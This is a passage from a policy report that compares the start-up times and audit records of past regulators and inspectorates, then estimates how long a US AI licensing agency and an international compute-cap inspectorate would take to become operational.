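The government AI bodies are too new to have been independently evaluated. Independent evaluators have assessed all five older agencies and found faults in each. Comparing the cases shows which advantages were associated with starting early and which, if any, were associated with doing the job well.

Times in the table are in months from the founding instrument or, for the British and American AI bodies, from the government's announcement.

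| Body | Legal start | First core act | Full workload | Independent verdict | Staff inherited | Preparation before legal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 3 | 3½ (inspection order), 9½ (licence) | 3 for inherited licences, at least 46 for security rules | 63: unsatisfactory | Most of its early staff | 3 months, after 17 years of regulation by its predecessor |
| TSA | 3 | 5½ | 12 for passengers, over 13 for bags | 34: unsatisfactory | 1,034 FAA staff, no screeners | 3 months |
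| CFPB | 12 for banks, 17½ for other lenders | Under 15 (examination), 24 (enforcement) | Not reached by 50 | 44: mixed | 232, about a third | 12 months |
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | 44 | Under 54 | 113 for declared plants | 84: effectiveness unknown | About 40 inspectors | Studies from 1967, model agreement in 1970–71 |
| OPCW | 51½ | 53 | 61 for weapons sites, full programme not reached by 119 | 117: too few inspections | None | About 50 months |
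| British AI institute | None | 8 (voluntary test) | Not reached | None | One researcher | No powers to prepare for |
| US AI centre | None | 12½ (voluntary test) | Not reached | None | Support from its parent agency | No powers to prepare for |
| EU AI Office | 25½ | 26 (information request) | 37½ at the earliest | None | A group of Commission officials | 25½ months |

### Early powers and late verdicts

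The three US regulators all had their first powers within a year. Legal start comes early in national cases because a government can set the date. The first outside verdict came much later, about 31 months after legal start for TSA, 32 for the CFPB, 40 for the IAEA, 60 for the NRC and 65 for the OPCW.

Some of the wait for an audit was unavoidable, because auditors need a record of work to examine. The rest depended on when someone decided to do the audit, so the gap between 34 and 63 months is weak evidence of which agency matured faster.

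Auditors look for faults, so some criticism is normal, but several of the faults they found involved an agency's main job. Testers got weapons past TSA's screeners, and GAO could not tell whether the IAEA would detect a diversion of nuclear material.

The full workload column is the hardest to compare. The NRC took only three months because it inherited its caseload. TSA, which took 12 months, is the only agency with a newly recruited workforce that covered its main task within five years of its founding instrument. The OPCW took 61 months, but it spent 51½ of those waiting for the convention to take effect.

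### Inherited staff, preparation and deadlines

Inherited staff helped some agencies act early, but did not guarantee speed and were not always necessary. The NRC could order inspections at 23 reactors in its first two weeks because it already had inspectors. The IAEA also started with an inspectorate, but needed more than nine years to bring the main industrial countries under the new safeguards. TSA inherited no screeners and staffed 429 airports in one year. GAO also saw a drawback in the NRC's inherited staff. It thought the former Atomic Energy Commission employees were unlikely to question policies they had helped to write.

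Preparation seems to have shortened the time between an agency getting its powers and using them, though less than one might expect. The OPCW began inspecting within about two months of its legal start, and the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests after three weeks. But TSA, with only three months to prepare, put its first federal screeners to work about 2½ months after its legal start, and the CFPB took about as long to begin examining banks after a full year of preparation. This is probably because TSA could train a screener in weeks, while bank examiners typically need years. Preparation also did little to resolve questions that only governments could settle. The OPCW's preparatory commission left 63 items unresolved, and the CFPB finished its preparatory year without a director.

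Fixed deadlines worked when the agency could do the work itself or pay someone to do it. TSA met its deadline for passenger screening but missed the one for baggage, which depended on manufacturers and airport construction. Deadlines that applied to other governments had less effect. Only 36 per cent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members filed their declarations on time, and in March 2026 most EU countries had still not told the Commission who their contact points were, seven months after the deadline.

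An agency facing a deadline also concentrates on whatever measure the law sets. TSA had its screeners in place on the required day but was months late with their background checks.

### Money, hiring freedom and contractors

TSA's crisis budget let it hire very quickly, and its recruitment contract grew to seven times the original ceiling. The CFPB is the clearest case of an agency that had money but did not hire quickly. It drew about a third of the funds available to it in its first full year and was still short of staff three years later. The British and American AI bodies had very different budgets but took about the same time to publish their first evaluations, though the Americans had British help.

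Shortages of money did more harm once agencies were running than during start-up. The OPCW cut its industry inspections in 2001 because it couldn't pay for them all, and budget limits held back the IAEA's inspectorate in the 1980s. For a new agency, assurance of continued funding may matter more than a large first-year budget.

Freedom to set their own pay and hiring rules helped agencies most when suitable people already existed. Britain could recruit researchers from AI companies by paying more than normal civil service salaries. The TSA could hire people with a high-school diploma and train them. The CFPB could match Federal Reserve pay, but most of its fully qualified examiners had earned their certificates at other regulators. Higher pay could therefore draw experts from other agencies faster than it could increase the total number of experts.

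TSA could not have met its passenger-screening deadline without contractors. Pearson and Lockheed Martin could work quickly because TSA had defined the job and written the tests. But TSA had too few people to supervise its contractors, just as the NRC had too few inspectors to check the construction work it left to utilities.

### Leadership and the need for other people's consent

A vacancy at the top delays an agency when the law makes some of its powers depend on having a director. The CFPB, for example, could not supervise payday lenders until it had one. Otherwise, what leaders want seems to matter more than how soon they arrive. TSA met its passenger deadline under an acting head. The NRC had all five commissioners within days of opening, yet GAO blamed most of its slowness on the commissioners.

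Of the eight possible causes, having to wait for outsiders to act best explains why some agencies took longer to reach a full workload. The IAEA had to wait until 1977 for the Euratom countries and Japan. The OPCW could not inspect American commercial plants until seven years after the convention opened for signature, because Congress and the administration took so long to apply it to private companies. TSA's passenger screening and the NRC's inherited licensing were ready within a year, and both depended only on people the government could hire or give orders to.

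The need for foreign consent or additional national laws explains less about how well an agency worked than about how soon it was ready. The NRC needed no foreign government's consent and no national law beyond its own, but its work received one of the worst assessments of the five agencies.

### Too few people, or not knowing what to look for

An agency may fall short because it has too few staff or because its staff are looking for the wrong thing. TSA's unfinished background checks and the IAEA's difficulties when the Euratom plants joined were mainly staffing problems. The CFPB's late reports were partly a staffing problem, but its examiners also faced new legal questions about non-bank lenders. More recruits would have helped all three agencies, at least once the recruits were trained.

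Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC already had reports of similar events at other plants, but it had given nobody the job of analysing them together. Hiring more staff would therefore probably not have prevented the accident. When the commissioners finally created an office to analyse such reports, it was working within about three months.

Nor would more inspectors have done much for the IAEA in Iraq, where the rules kept them to declared material.

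Both agencies needed new priorities or new rights as well as new knowledge. The IAEA had thought about secret programmes but expected governments to refuse the searches needed to find them, and the NRC had reasons not to look too hard at problems that could hold up licences. An accident prompted the NRC to change course after more than four years, and a war prompted the IAEA to do so after 21 years under the NPT. The timing depended on those events, so another agency can't use either figure to plan how long it will take to learn.

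### Three more bodies

Three bodies outside the original five provide a check on these findings. One borrowed its experts, one took over a well-understood task, and one has spent three decades preparing for a treaty that is not in force.

| Milestone | UN Special Commission in Iraq, from 3 April 1991 | Britain's safeguards regulator, from June 2018 | Test-ban preparatory commission, from 24 September 1996 |
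|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 14 May 1991, about 1½ months | 31 December 2020, about 30 months | Not reached |
| First core act | First chemical inspection, 9 June 1991, about 2 months | Inspections during 2021, under 43 months | First certified monitoring facilities, 2000, 39 to 51 months |
| Full workload | Monitoring centre in Baghdad, 1994, 33 to 45 months, with some programmes still hidden | All holders of nuclear material, 2021, under 43 months | Not reached after 29 years |
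| Independent verdict | UN panel, 1999, about 8 years: most banned weapons work eliminated | IAEA review, November 2021, about 41 months: favourable | North Korea's nuclear test, 9 October 2006, about 120 months: detected |

### Borrowed experts in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work with UNSCOM's help. No international inspectorate existed in UNSCOM's three fields, so UNSCOM had no existing staff to take over. A United Nations chronology dates UNSCOM's first chemical inspection to 9 June 1991, 67 days after the resolution that created the commission.

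UNSCOM started this fast by borrowing almost everything. In its first months it had no more than about a dozen officers and experts at headquarters, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by its successor, UNMOVIC. Governments lent inspectors from their defence laboratories and from their teams at the chemical weapons negotiations, and usually kept paying their salaries. Britain alone supplied five people, including the leader, for the first biological inspection that August, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Training before a mission normally lasted between a few days and a week, compared with the 20 weeks that the OPCW's first inspectors later had.

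Inspectors also had extraordinary rights to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, interview people and take samples out of the country. Even so, the start was rough. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, recalled "improvisation and a degree of experimental chaos" in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Until August 1991 the inspectors flew in on a leased Romanian airliner that was barely airworthy.

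The drawback of borrowing staff was high turnover. Until 1993 many of the experts at headquarters stayed between a few months and a year, and most inspectors took part in only one or two missions. UNSCOM then realised that it needed people who knew the history of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to Tucker, the signs of weapons work at a factory with legitimate uses are often subtle, and people who had been on several inspections were better at spotting them.

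This learning could take years, as it did with Iraq's biological programme. Iraq at first denied having one, then said that ten scientists had done defensive research. Inspectors noticed that Iraq's list of them contained senior officials and technical staff but hardly any managers between them. They also found that a drier at a supposed pesticide factory made particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to lodge deep in the lungs. UNSCOM reported its suspicions in December 1994. Iraq admitted the programme's scope only in August 1995, 52 months after UNSCOM was created, when the head of Iraq's weapons industries had defected. UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians in the programme.

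Iraq's deception accounts for much of that delay. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes an inspection system that developed by "learning on the job" and had to switch from checking Iraq's declarations to investigating them. It also warns that other inspectorates are unlikely to receive such sweeping powers, which followed a military defeat. The case still supports the distinction between staffing and learning, because UNSCOM had experts, access and foreign intelligence within months but needed years to understand what Iraq was hiding.

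It managed this without secure funding. By October 1996 it had spent close to $120 million, mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions, and its chairman warned that it would have to start shutting down in January without new money. Income from Iraqi oil sales then kept it running.

A UN panel judged UNSCOM's results fairly good, concluding in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", though the Arms Control Association notes that the panel considered important questions still open. But UNSCOM's dependence on a few governments had created a strong impression that the United States influenced it. That year the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own staff. UNMOVIC had a better structure, an archive and experienced people to recruit, but it did not inspect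 anything in Iraq until 2002 because Iraq kept inspectors out.

### Britain takes over from Euratom

Britain had a much easier task. Euratom had long inspected Britain's civilian nuclear material, and leaving the European Union meant replacing those inspections. In 2017 the government asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, to build a national system, according to ONR (2020). Britain signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the closest equivalent to a founding instrument, in June 2018. ONR took over from Euratom on 31 December 2020.

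ONR's safeguards team grew from six people to 26. ONR (2022) reported after the first year that in 2021 the team regulated every holder of the relevant material, from the Sellafield nuclear site to universities. The IAEA gave positive feedback that November, but this is ONR's own account, so it deserves less weight than a published audit.

ONR fits the pattern because it had experienced colleagues, at least three years to prepare and a task whose rules others had worked out decades earlier. It aimed to match Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*. Alan Homer, who led the safeguards work, gave part of the credit to the maturity of Britain's 70-year-old nuclear industry.

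Britain originally expected to leave Euratom on 29 March 2019. Utility Week reported that when the government published its first quarterly progress report, ONR had recruited 13 safeguards officers, just over half the number it needed, and they were still in training. The Brexit withdrawal agreement then kept Euratom's rules in force until the end of 2020, which gave ONR 21 more months to prepare. It is unclear how ONR would have coped without them.

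### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO, began work in Vienna the following March. The treaty will take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine had not done so by February 2026, so the commission has now been preparing for more than 29 years.

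It has nevertheless built most of a worldwide network for detecting explosions, with instruments that pick up tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. The first facilities were ready in 2000. There were 83 by the end of 2003, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003*, and Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban* gives 213 for October 2007. The total reached 300 in 2019 and was 307 at the end of 2025, out of a planned 337.

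Progress on the CTBT's International Monitoring System slowed from 36 facilities in 2003 to seven in the six years after 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* explains that the last few sites pose the hardest logistical and political problems. Host governments look like a larger obstacle than staffing. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that only 50 of the 89 states that host or will host facilities had signed an agreement on how the commission may work there. A staff shortage can hardly explain the slowdown, since only 5 per cent of the secretariat's posts were vacant in 2025. Some of the older equipment is reaching the end of its useful life before the network is complete.

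The system faced its first real test on 9 October 2006, when North Korea set off a nuclear explosion. The network was only about 60 per cent operational, according to CTBTO, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. Member states received a first automatic analysis in less than two hours. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. Few inspectorates have passed a test so clearly, but the commission had the advantage of looking for physical signals that scientists already understood and that instruments could detect without the offending state's cooperation.

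Smaller explosions are harder to detect. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). When reports emerged of possible tests in the hundreds of tonnes on 22 June 2020, the commission could say only that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The treaty provides other ways to investigate, but nobody can use them until it is in force. Until then, on-site inspectors can only practise, and in 2025 the commission was preparing for its first full field exercise since 2014.

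The test-ban commission shows that a preparatory body can build and run much of a verification system before it has legal powers. But three decades of preparation have not given it the right to inspect suspicious sites.

### Limits of the comparison

Eleven agencies are too few to separate the effects of eight possible causes, especially when the causes occurred together. TSA had crisis money, a firm deadline, freedom over hiring and large contractors, so it is impossible to tell from that case alone whether it needed all of them. Conclusions are safer when a possible cause was present but the expected result did not follow, as with the CFPB, which had ample funding.

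The agencies' tasks also differ too much for a simple ranking, so TSA's 12 months and the IAEA's 113 are not directly comparable. Checking a passenger's bag takes minutes and uses the same procedure each time. Judging a reactor design can take more than a year, and finding a secret weapons programme has no natural end point.

All five main agencies survived their early years, so the timings are probably too optimistic. Including the test-ban commission corrects for this only a little, because it has survived too.

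Disasters also distort assessments of the agencies. Three Mile Island and the Gulf War exposed weaknesses that ordinary audits had missed or that nobody had acted on. An equally weak agency that had better luck might look competent. GAO's 1980 audit of the NRC is less affected by this problem, because Congress had set the audit's date in advance.

Judgement also played a large part in choosing the agencies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly picked case studies for AI regulation by intuition and warn that this probably leaves out important lessons, a criticism that also applies to these five. The Environmental Protection Agency scored far above every other US regulator in their search, and they single out the federal office that licenses commercial space launches as particularly relevant to AI. Neither is in the table, and a slow, well-judged start at one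 or a fast start at the other could change the conclusions drawn here.

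## How long a national AI licensing agency would take

If the president signed a licensing law on 1 July 2027, the precedents suggest the new agency would issue its first AI licence between January 2028 and July 2030. The first outside audit of its work would probably appear between May 2030 and late 2033. These ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows whether Congress would build on an existing institute or whether it would act before or after a disaster.

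### The proposals in December 2026

Congress has three serious bills on advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

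The proposed SAFE AI Act comes close to licensing. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards before a company released them or used them internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Most of these rules would start 18 months after the law was signed, so if it were signed on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029.

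The version of the *FRONTIER Act* that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 has the most detailed timetable. It would license the organisations that check AI companies, but not the models themselves. A developer's duties would depend on its size. "Large" developers have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI, both over three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

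| Step in the July version | Time allowed | If signed on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator issues rules for company safety plans and for licensing verifiers, and opens a channel for incident reports | 180 days | 28 December 2027 |
| Large developers publish safety plans, hire compliance auditors and register | 1 year | 1 July 2028 |
| Very large developers hire a licensed verifier | 1 year after the regulator licenses the first verifier able to take on work | 1 July 2029, if that licence came on 1 July 2028 |
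| Verifiers submit their first reports | 6 months or less after that | About the end of 2029 |

Even if the regulator licensed its first verifier within a year, it might wait 30 months for a verifier's judgement of a leading company. If no verifier qualified, the deadline for hiring one would never arrive. The 180 days for writing rules also look short, because the bill requires the usual public notice and comment, and the CFPB gave itself nine months to finish a rule after receiving comments.

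The bill would avoid one delay that hurt the CFPB. The commerce secretary would appoint the regulator's head, an under secretary for AI security, and the July text does not require Senate consent. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

The only current deadlines are voluntary ones under the White House's September accord with AI companies. Developers of the most advanced models have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired. Google has separately proposed a review up to 30 days before release, which would require the reviewer to have its staff and tests already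 in place.

### Seven stages

The estimates below are for AI licensing in which a developer can't release a covered model until the agency approves it. They assume about five leading developers, each submitting several models a year.

| Stage | Likely time | Counted from | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint leaders | 1–18 months | Signature | NRC, 3½ months; CFPB, 17½ |
| Hire enough evaluators to begin | 3–24 months | Signature | UNSCOM's borrowed experts, 2 months; Britain's 30 technical staff, 13; CFPB, still short after 50 |
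| Write the rules and bring them into force | 3–30 months | Signature | TSA, 3 months; EU AI Office, 25½; CFPB's main mortgage rule, 30 to issue and 42 to take effect |
| Secure access to models | 1–3 months | Rules in force | EU AI Office's first formal requests, 3 weeks |
| Decide the first licence | 2–10 months | Rules in force | TSA's first screeners, 2½ months; NRC's first reactor licence, 6½; CFPB's first written findings, about 10 |
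| Cover all developers | 6–24 months | First licence | TSA's airports, 6½ months; OPCW's weapons sites, about 8; CFPB, unfinished after about 36 |
| Undergo an outside audit | 22–60 months | All developers covered | TSA, 22 months; OPCW, 56; NRC, 60 |

The estimate for gaining access to models is short because licensing gives developers a reason to grant it. Britain's institute had to persuade companies to share their models, whereas a licensing agency could leave an application undecided until the developer gave the agency's testers access. This would help much less with models that a company used internally and never submitted.

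An outside auditor needs perhaps a year of an agency's full-scale work to examine, then most of another year to test, write and publish, which is consistent with the 22 months at TSA. Congress could get an audit that early by ordering one in the founding law. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar on a smaller scale by having GAO, the government's auditor, report every year on whether there were enough independent verifiers. Those reports would help Congress spot a shortage, but they wouldn't show whether the verifiers' judgements were right.

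The first three stages can run side by side, since an agency can recruit while it drafts rules. The last three have to follow each other. Access happens while the agency is working on the first licence, so it adds no time of its own:

**months to first audit = longest of (leaders, evaluators, rules) + first licence + remaining developers + audit**

### A law signed on 1 July 2027

In the first version of the example, Congress gives licensing powers to the existing federal testing centre and allows it a year to prepare, as it allowed the CFPB. In the second, Congress creates a new agency in ordinary political conditions. In the third, an AI disaster has just happened, and Congress orders the agency to start within three months. Figures in brackets are months after the law is signed.

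| Stage | Existing institute, prepared | From scratch | Rushed after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders appointed | October 2027 (3) | July 2028 (12) | August 2027 (1), acting |
| Enough evaluators to begin | July 2028 (12) | July 2029 (24) | October 2027 (3), mostly borrowed |
| Rules in force | July 2028 (12) | January 2030 (30) | October 2027 (3), interim |
| Access to the first model | August 2028 (13) | February 2030 (31) | November 2027 (4) |
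| First licence | October 2028 (15) | July 2030 (36) | January 2028 (6) |
| All developers covered | July 2029 (24) | January 2032 (54) | July 2028 (12) |
| First outside audit | May 2031 (46) | November 2033 (76) | May 2030 (34) |

For the agency built from scratch, the total is 30 + 6 + 18 + 22 = 76 months. Rule-writing determines when it can open. Finishing the rules in 18 months would move the whole schedule forward by only six months, because the agency would still need 24 months to hire enough evaluators. Faster hiring alone would not bring the opening forward, though a larger staff could shorten the 18 months spent reaching the remaining developers.

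In the prepared version, the rules and the evaluators are both due at month 12, so a delay to either would postpone every later step. The assumption about leaders is also optimistic, because the federal centre still had no permanent director in November 2026.

The crisis version follows TSA closely and has the same weakness. Its agency would issue a licence nine months before the prepared one and cover every developer a year earlier. But it would rely on borrowed staff, some of whom would soon leave, as UNSCOM's did, and on interim rules that it would have to replace while handling applications. A short course like the one TSA gave its screeners would not teach someone to judge competently whether an advanced AI system might escape human control.

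None of these dates marks when the agency would reach operating capacity. If the prepared agency passed its first audit in May 2031, it would probably have reached operating capacity during the preceding two years. But auditors found serious faults at all five of the older agencies, so either version of the agency seems more likely to fail its first audit than to pass. If repairs and a second audit took two years, the prepared agency would pass in May 2033 and the rushed one in May 2032. The rushed agency would have more to repair, so its one-year lead is too small to rely on.

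### What could make it faster

The small number of companies is the best reason to expect a shorter timeline. Khan thinks that with only about five leading developers, having the government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than waiting for a private testing industry to form. This would help most in the later stages. If the agency built from scratch could cover all developers six months after its first licence, instead of 18, it would reach its first audit in November 2032, a year sooner.

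Each decision would still be hard, even with few licensees. The NRC took months over reactors it already knew how to review. Each AI developer could afford excellent lawyers, and each early decision would set a precedent for the others. An AI agency that misjudged one developer in five might miss the danger it exists to prevent, whereas a bank examiner can misjudge one lender in a hundred and still do fairly well.

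The evaluators that governments already employ would also help, and they account for much of the difference between the first two versions. The United States has fewer of them than Britain. A new agency might recruit from the federal centre, which would get the agency running sooner but leave the centre short of staff. The FRONTIER Act's design could spread the same people even more thinly, because the regulator would need experts to judge the verifiers while the verifiers were also trying to hire them.

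AI tools could take over some of the reviewing. They can already run large numbers of tests, and an agency could use them to compare a developer's safety report with its records or to sort public comments on a draft rule. But in the prepared version, licensing the first developer and then the rest takes only 12 of the 46 months, so halving that time would save six months. The tools would not speed up a Senate vote or a court case, and the agency would have to check that they were reliable, particularly if one of its licensees had built them.

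### What could make it slower

AI companies can outbid the government for almost anyone it wants to hire. Britain's special allowance has attracted good people, but the institute they joined makes no licensing decisions. A licensing agency also needs staff willing to write rules, document refusals and defend them in court, and that work may appeal less to researchers. The bills could deal with pay directly. The FRONTIER Act's registration fees would not, because the July text sets them only high enough to cover the cost of registration.

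The lack of an agreed safety standard could cause a longer delay. The SAFE AI Act would require the government to write one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the standard would be whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Each would-be verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and the regulator would decide whether they were adequate.

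King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this as a strength in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, because methods can change without Congress rewriting the law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that also favours independent verifiers, makes a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that freezing a perfect set of rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with".

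Flexible rules would probably take less time to write. But the regulator would still have to decide what counts as good enough when it assessed the first verifier's methods, and an auditor would face the same problem when assessing the regulator. GAO could not measure the NRC's progress in 1980 because the agency's goals were too vague, and "benefits outweigh the risks" is no more precise. The flexible design may therefore lead to an earlier first licence, but not to an earlier finding that the regulator is working well.

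Delays from lawsuits are harder to predict. A developer could challenge the rules, a licence refusal or the appointment of the person who signed the rules. If a court let the rules operate during the case, the agency would lose staff time, but if it suspended them for a year before the first licence, that licence and everything after it would be delayed by up to a year. The crisis version is the most vulnerable to lawsuits, because an agency that skipped public comment or offered thin reasons would give opponents grounds for a challenge.

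Congress might also decide to study the problem first. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would give the government 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, according to Congress.wiki. Waiting for that plan before creating an agency would add at least a year to every date in the table. Congress can move more quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act was introduced only seven weeks after the discussion draft that contained its core, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

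### The pace of AI

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of a set of environments. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that humans could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

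That change took eight months. The prepared agency would need almost twice as long to issue its first licence, and the agency built from scratch would need four and a half times as long. If either agency chose its tests when the law was signed, those tests might no longer suit the models by the time it made a decision. Its first audit would examine judgements about systems that developers had long since replaced.

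A single benchmark is a poor guide to danger, because scores often rise in a burst and a model can get much better at reasoning puzzles without becoming much more useful to someone building a weapon. But even if dangerous abilities grew only a quarter as fast as those scores, they would change substantially within three years. An agency on any of these schedules would have to keep redesigning its tests, much as the IAEA had to replace a record system it had outgrown.

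The FRONTIER Act could make this harder. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. An increase could not take effect for at least 180 days. Raising the figure would spare small developers as large training runs became common. But better algorithms could let a model trained with less computing power do the same damage, a problem Scher and colleagues expect any fixed limit to face. The regulator would then have to ask Congress for a new law.

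### What a licence can do while the agency learns

A new agency can collect useful information long before it can judge a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the regulator would have 180 days to open a channel for these reports. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The bill requires the under secretary to review every incident report from a developer, which should help the agency avoid neglecting such reports as the NRC did before Three Mile Island.

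Registration would come next, after a year. A large developer that failed to register could not lawfully develop, release or operate a frontier model. The penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, would be small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Emergency powers matter more in this period because they depend least on a trained staff. The SAFE AI Act would grant them almost at once. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and the order would bind the company as soon as it was received. The secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as one restricting a model to certain users or requiring particular safeguards.

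Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The secretary would have to judge that risk using the government's published methods, if there were any, and in the first months there might be none. That would make an early order quicker to issue but harder to defend, which is a reason to publish even a rough method soon after the law passes.

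These powers suit a visible emergency but are less useful when a model merely looks worrying and nobody yet knows how to test it, which is likely to be the usual situation for a new agency. Congress could handle those cases with three temporary rules. Models already in use would get provisional permits, much as the EU gave developers extra time for models already on the market. A new model would need only the developer's own tests and spot checks by the agency, unless it clearly exceeded earlier models in a dangerous ability such as hacking. In that case the agency could delay its release for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and extend the delay once if it gave written reasons.

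The most important detail is what happens if the period ends before the agency has decided. Letting the developer release the model, as OpenAI's framework would, gives up control of the most dangerous models, but making the developer wait could delay a valuable product for months. A reasonable compromise would allow limited release to vetted users when the period ended, and general release only after the agency approved the model.

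Early approvals should also expire. A licence issued in October 2028 would rest on the agency's first tests and least experienced staff. If it lasted only 12 months, the agency would have to review the model again using what it had learned since. By contrast, the NRC kept licensing plants while leaving "generic" safety problems unresolved. Renewals would add to the agency's workload just as it was trying to reach every developer. With five companies, the extra work looks manageable, provided the agency can let a licence lapse when the developer has retired the model. Openly published model weights are an exception, because no regulator can recall them once people have downloaded copies. The agency would need to be confident about those models before first approving them.

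## How long a body enforcing a compute cap would take

One legislature can create a national licensing agency, but an international compute cap can't take effect until several governments have accepted it. If a treaty opened for signature on 1 July 2027, the precedents suggest that inspectors would cover the main declared data centres between August 2028 and March 2033, and all the declared sites between April 2030 and July 2035. The earlier date in each range is for an agreement among a few states. No precedent gives a date for finishing the search for undeclared sites.

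These estimates leave out negotiating the treaty, which could take longer than everything that follows. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I, their 1991 treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, on and off for nine years.

### Five steps, and who can take them

| Step | What one government can do | What needs a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Agree definitions and limits | Set a cap for its own territory | A common way of counting chips and operations |
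| Receive declarations | Make owners report their chips | A duty to share those reports with foreign inspectors |
| Check declared sites | Send its own inspectors | Entry for foreign inspectors |
| Monitor large training runs | Require approval and install meters | Equipment that rival governments both trust |
| Look for undeclared sites | Search at home and watch other countries by satellite | Short-notice inspections abroad |

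A government could do much of this before any treaty existed, but it would have little reason to limit only its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Besides choosing a number, the parties to a compute cap would have to agree on how to count operations and which chips to cover. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a building or a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. But it leaves the exact list of chips and the methods for monitoring chip factories to annexes that have yet to be written. Even the chemical weapons preparatory commission left some definitions unsettled.

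### What the proposals assume about timing

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most specific deadlines. Scher and colleagues call its numbers guesses, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of such an agreement.

Within 120 days of entry into force, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's high-end H100 chips. It would have to move the chips in those clusters into declared facilities and file a register of them. After that, it would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A government would have 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, but only once the United States and China had both approved it. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites.

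An appendix gives a second schedule for locating clusters, which can be set beside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for locating them | Time for a cluster of that size to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 2 years |

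The deadlines almost match the times in the last column, so the schedule seems to have been worked backwards from the danger. It shows how fast an inspectorate would need to be, but isn't evidence that one could be that fast. It also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to move small clusters into declared facilities, while the schedule allows two years to find them. Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention missed a 30-day deadline just for filing declarations.

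The appendix assumes that before the treaty takes effect, governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s, training staff and fitting out buildings to receive relocated chips. But the draft creates no preparatory commission to organise this work, and it doesn't specify how many ratifications would bring it into force. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path from early US–Chinese talks to the full agreement and beyond, but give no dates.

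Other proposals say more about technology than about institutions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long each tool would take to become available if governments were strongly committed:

| Tool | Estimated time |
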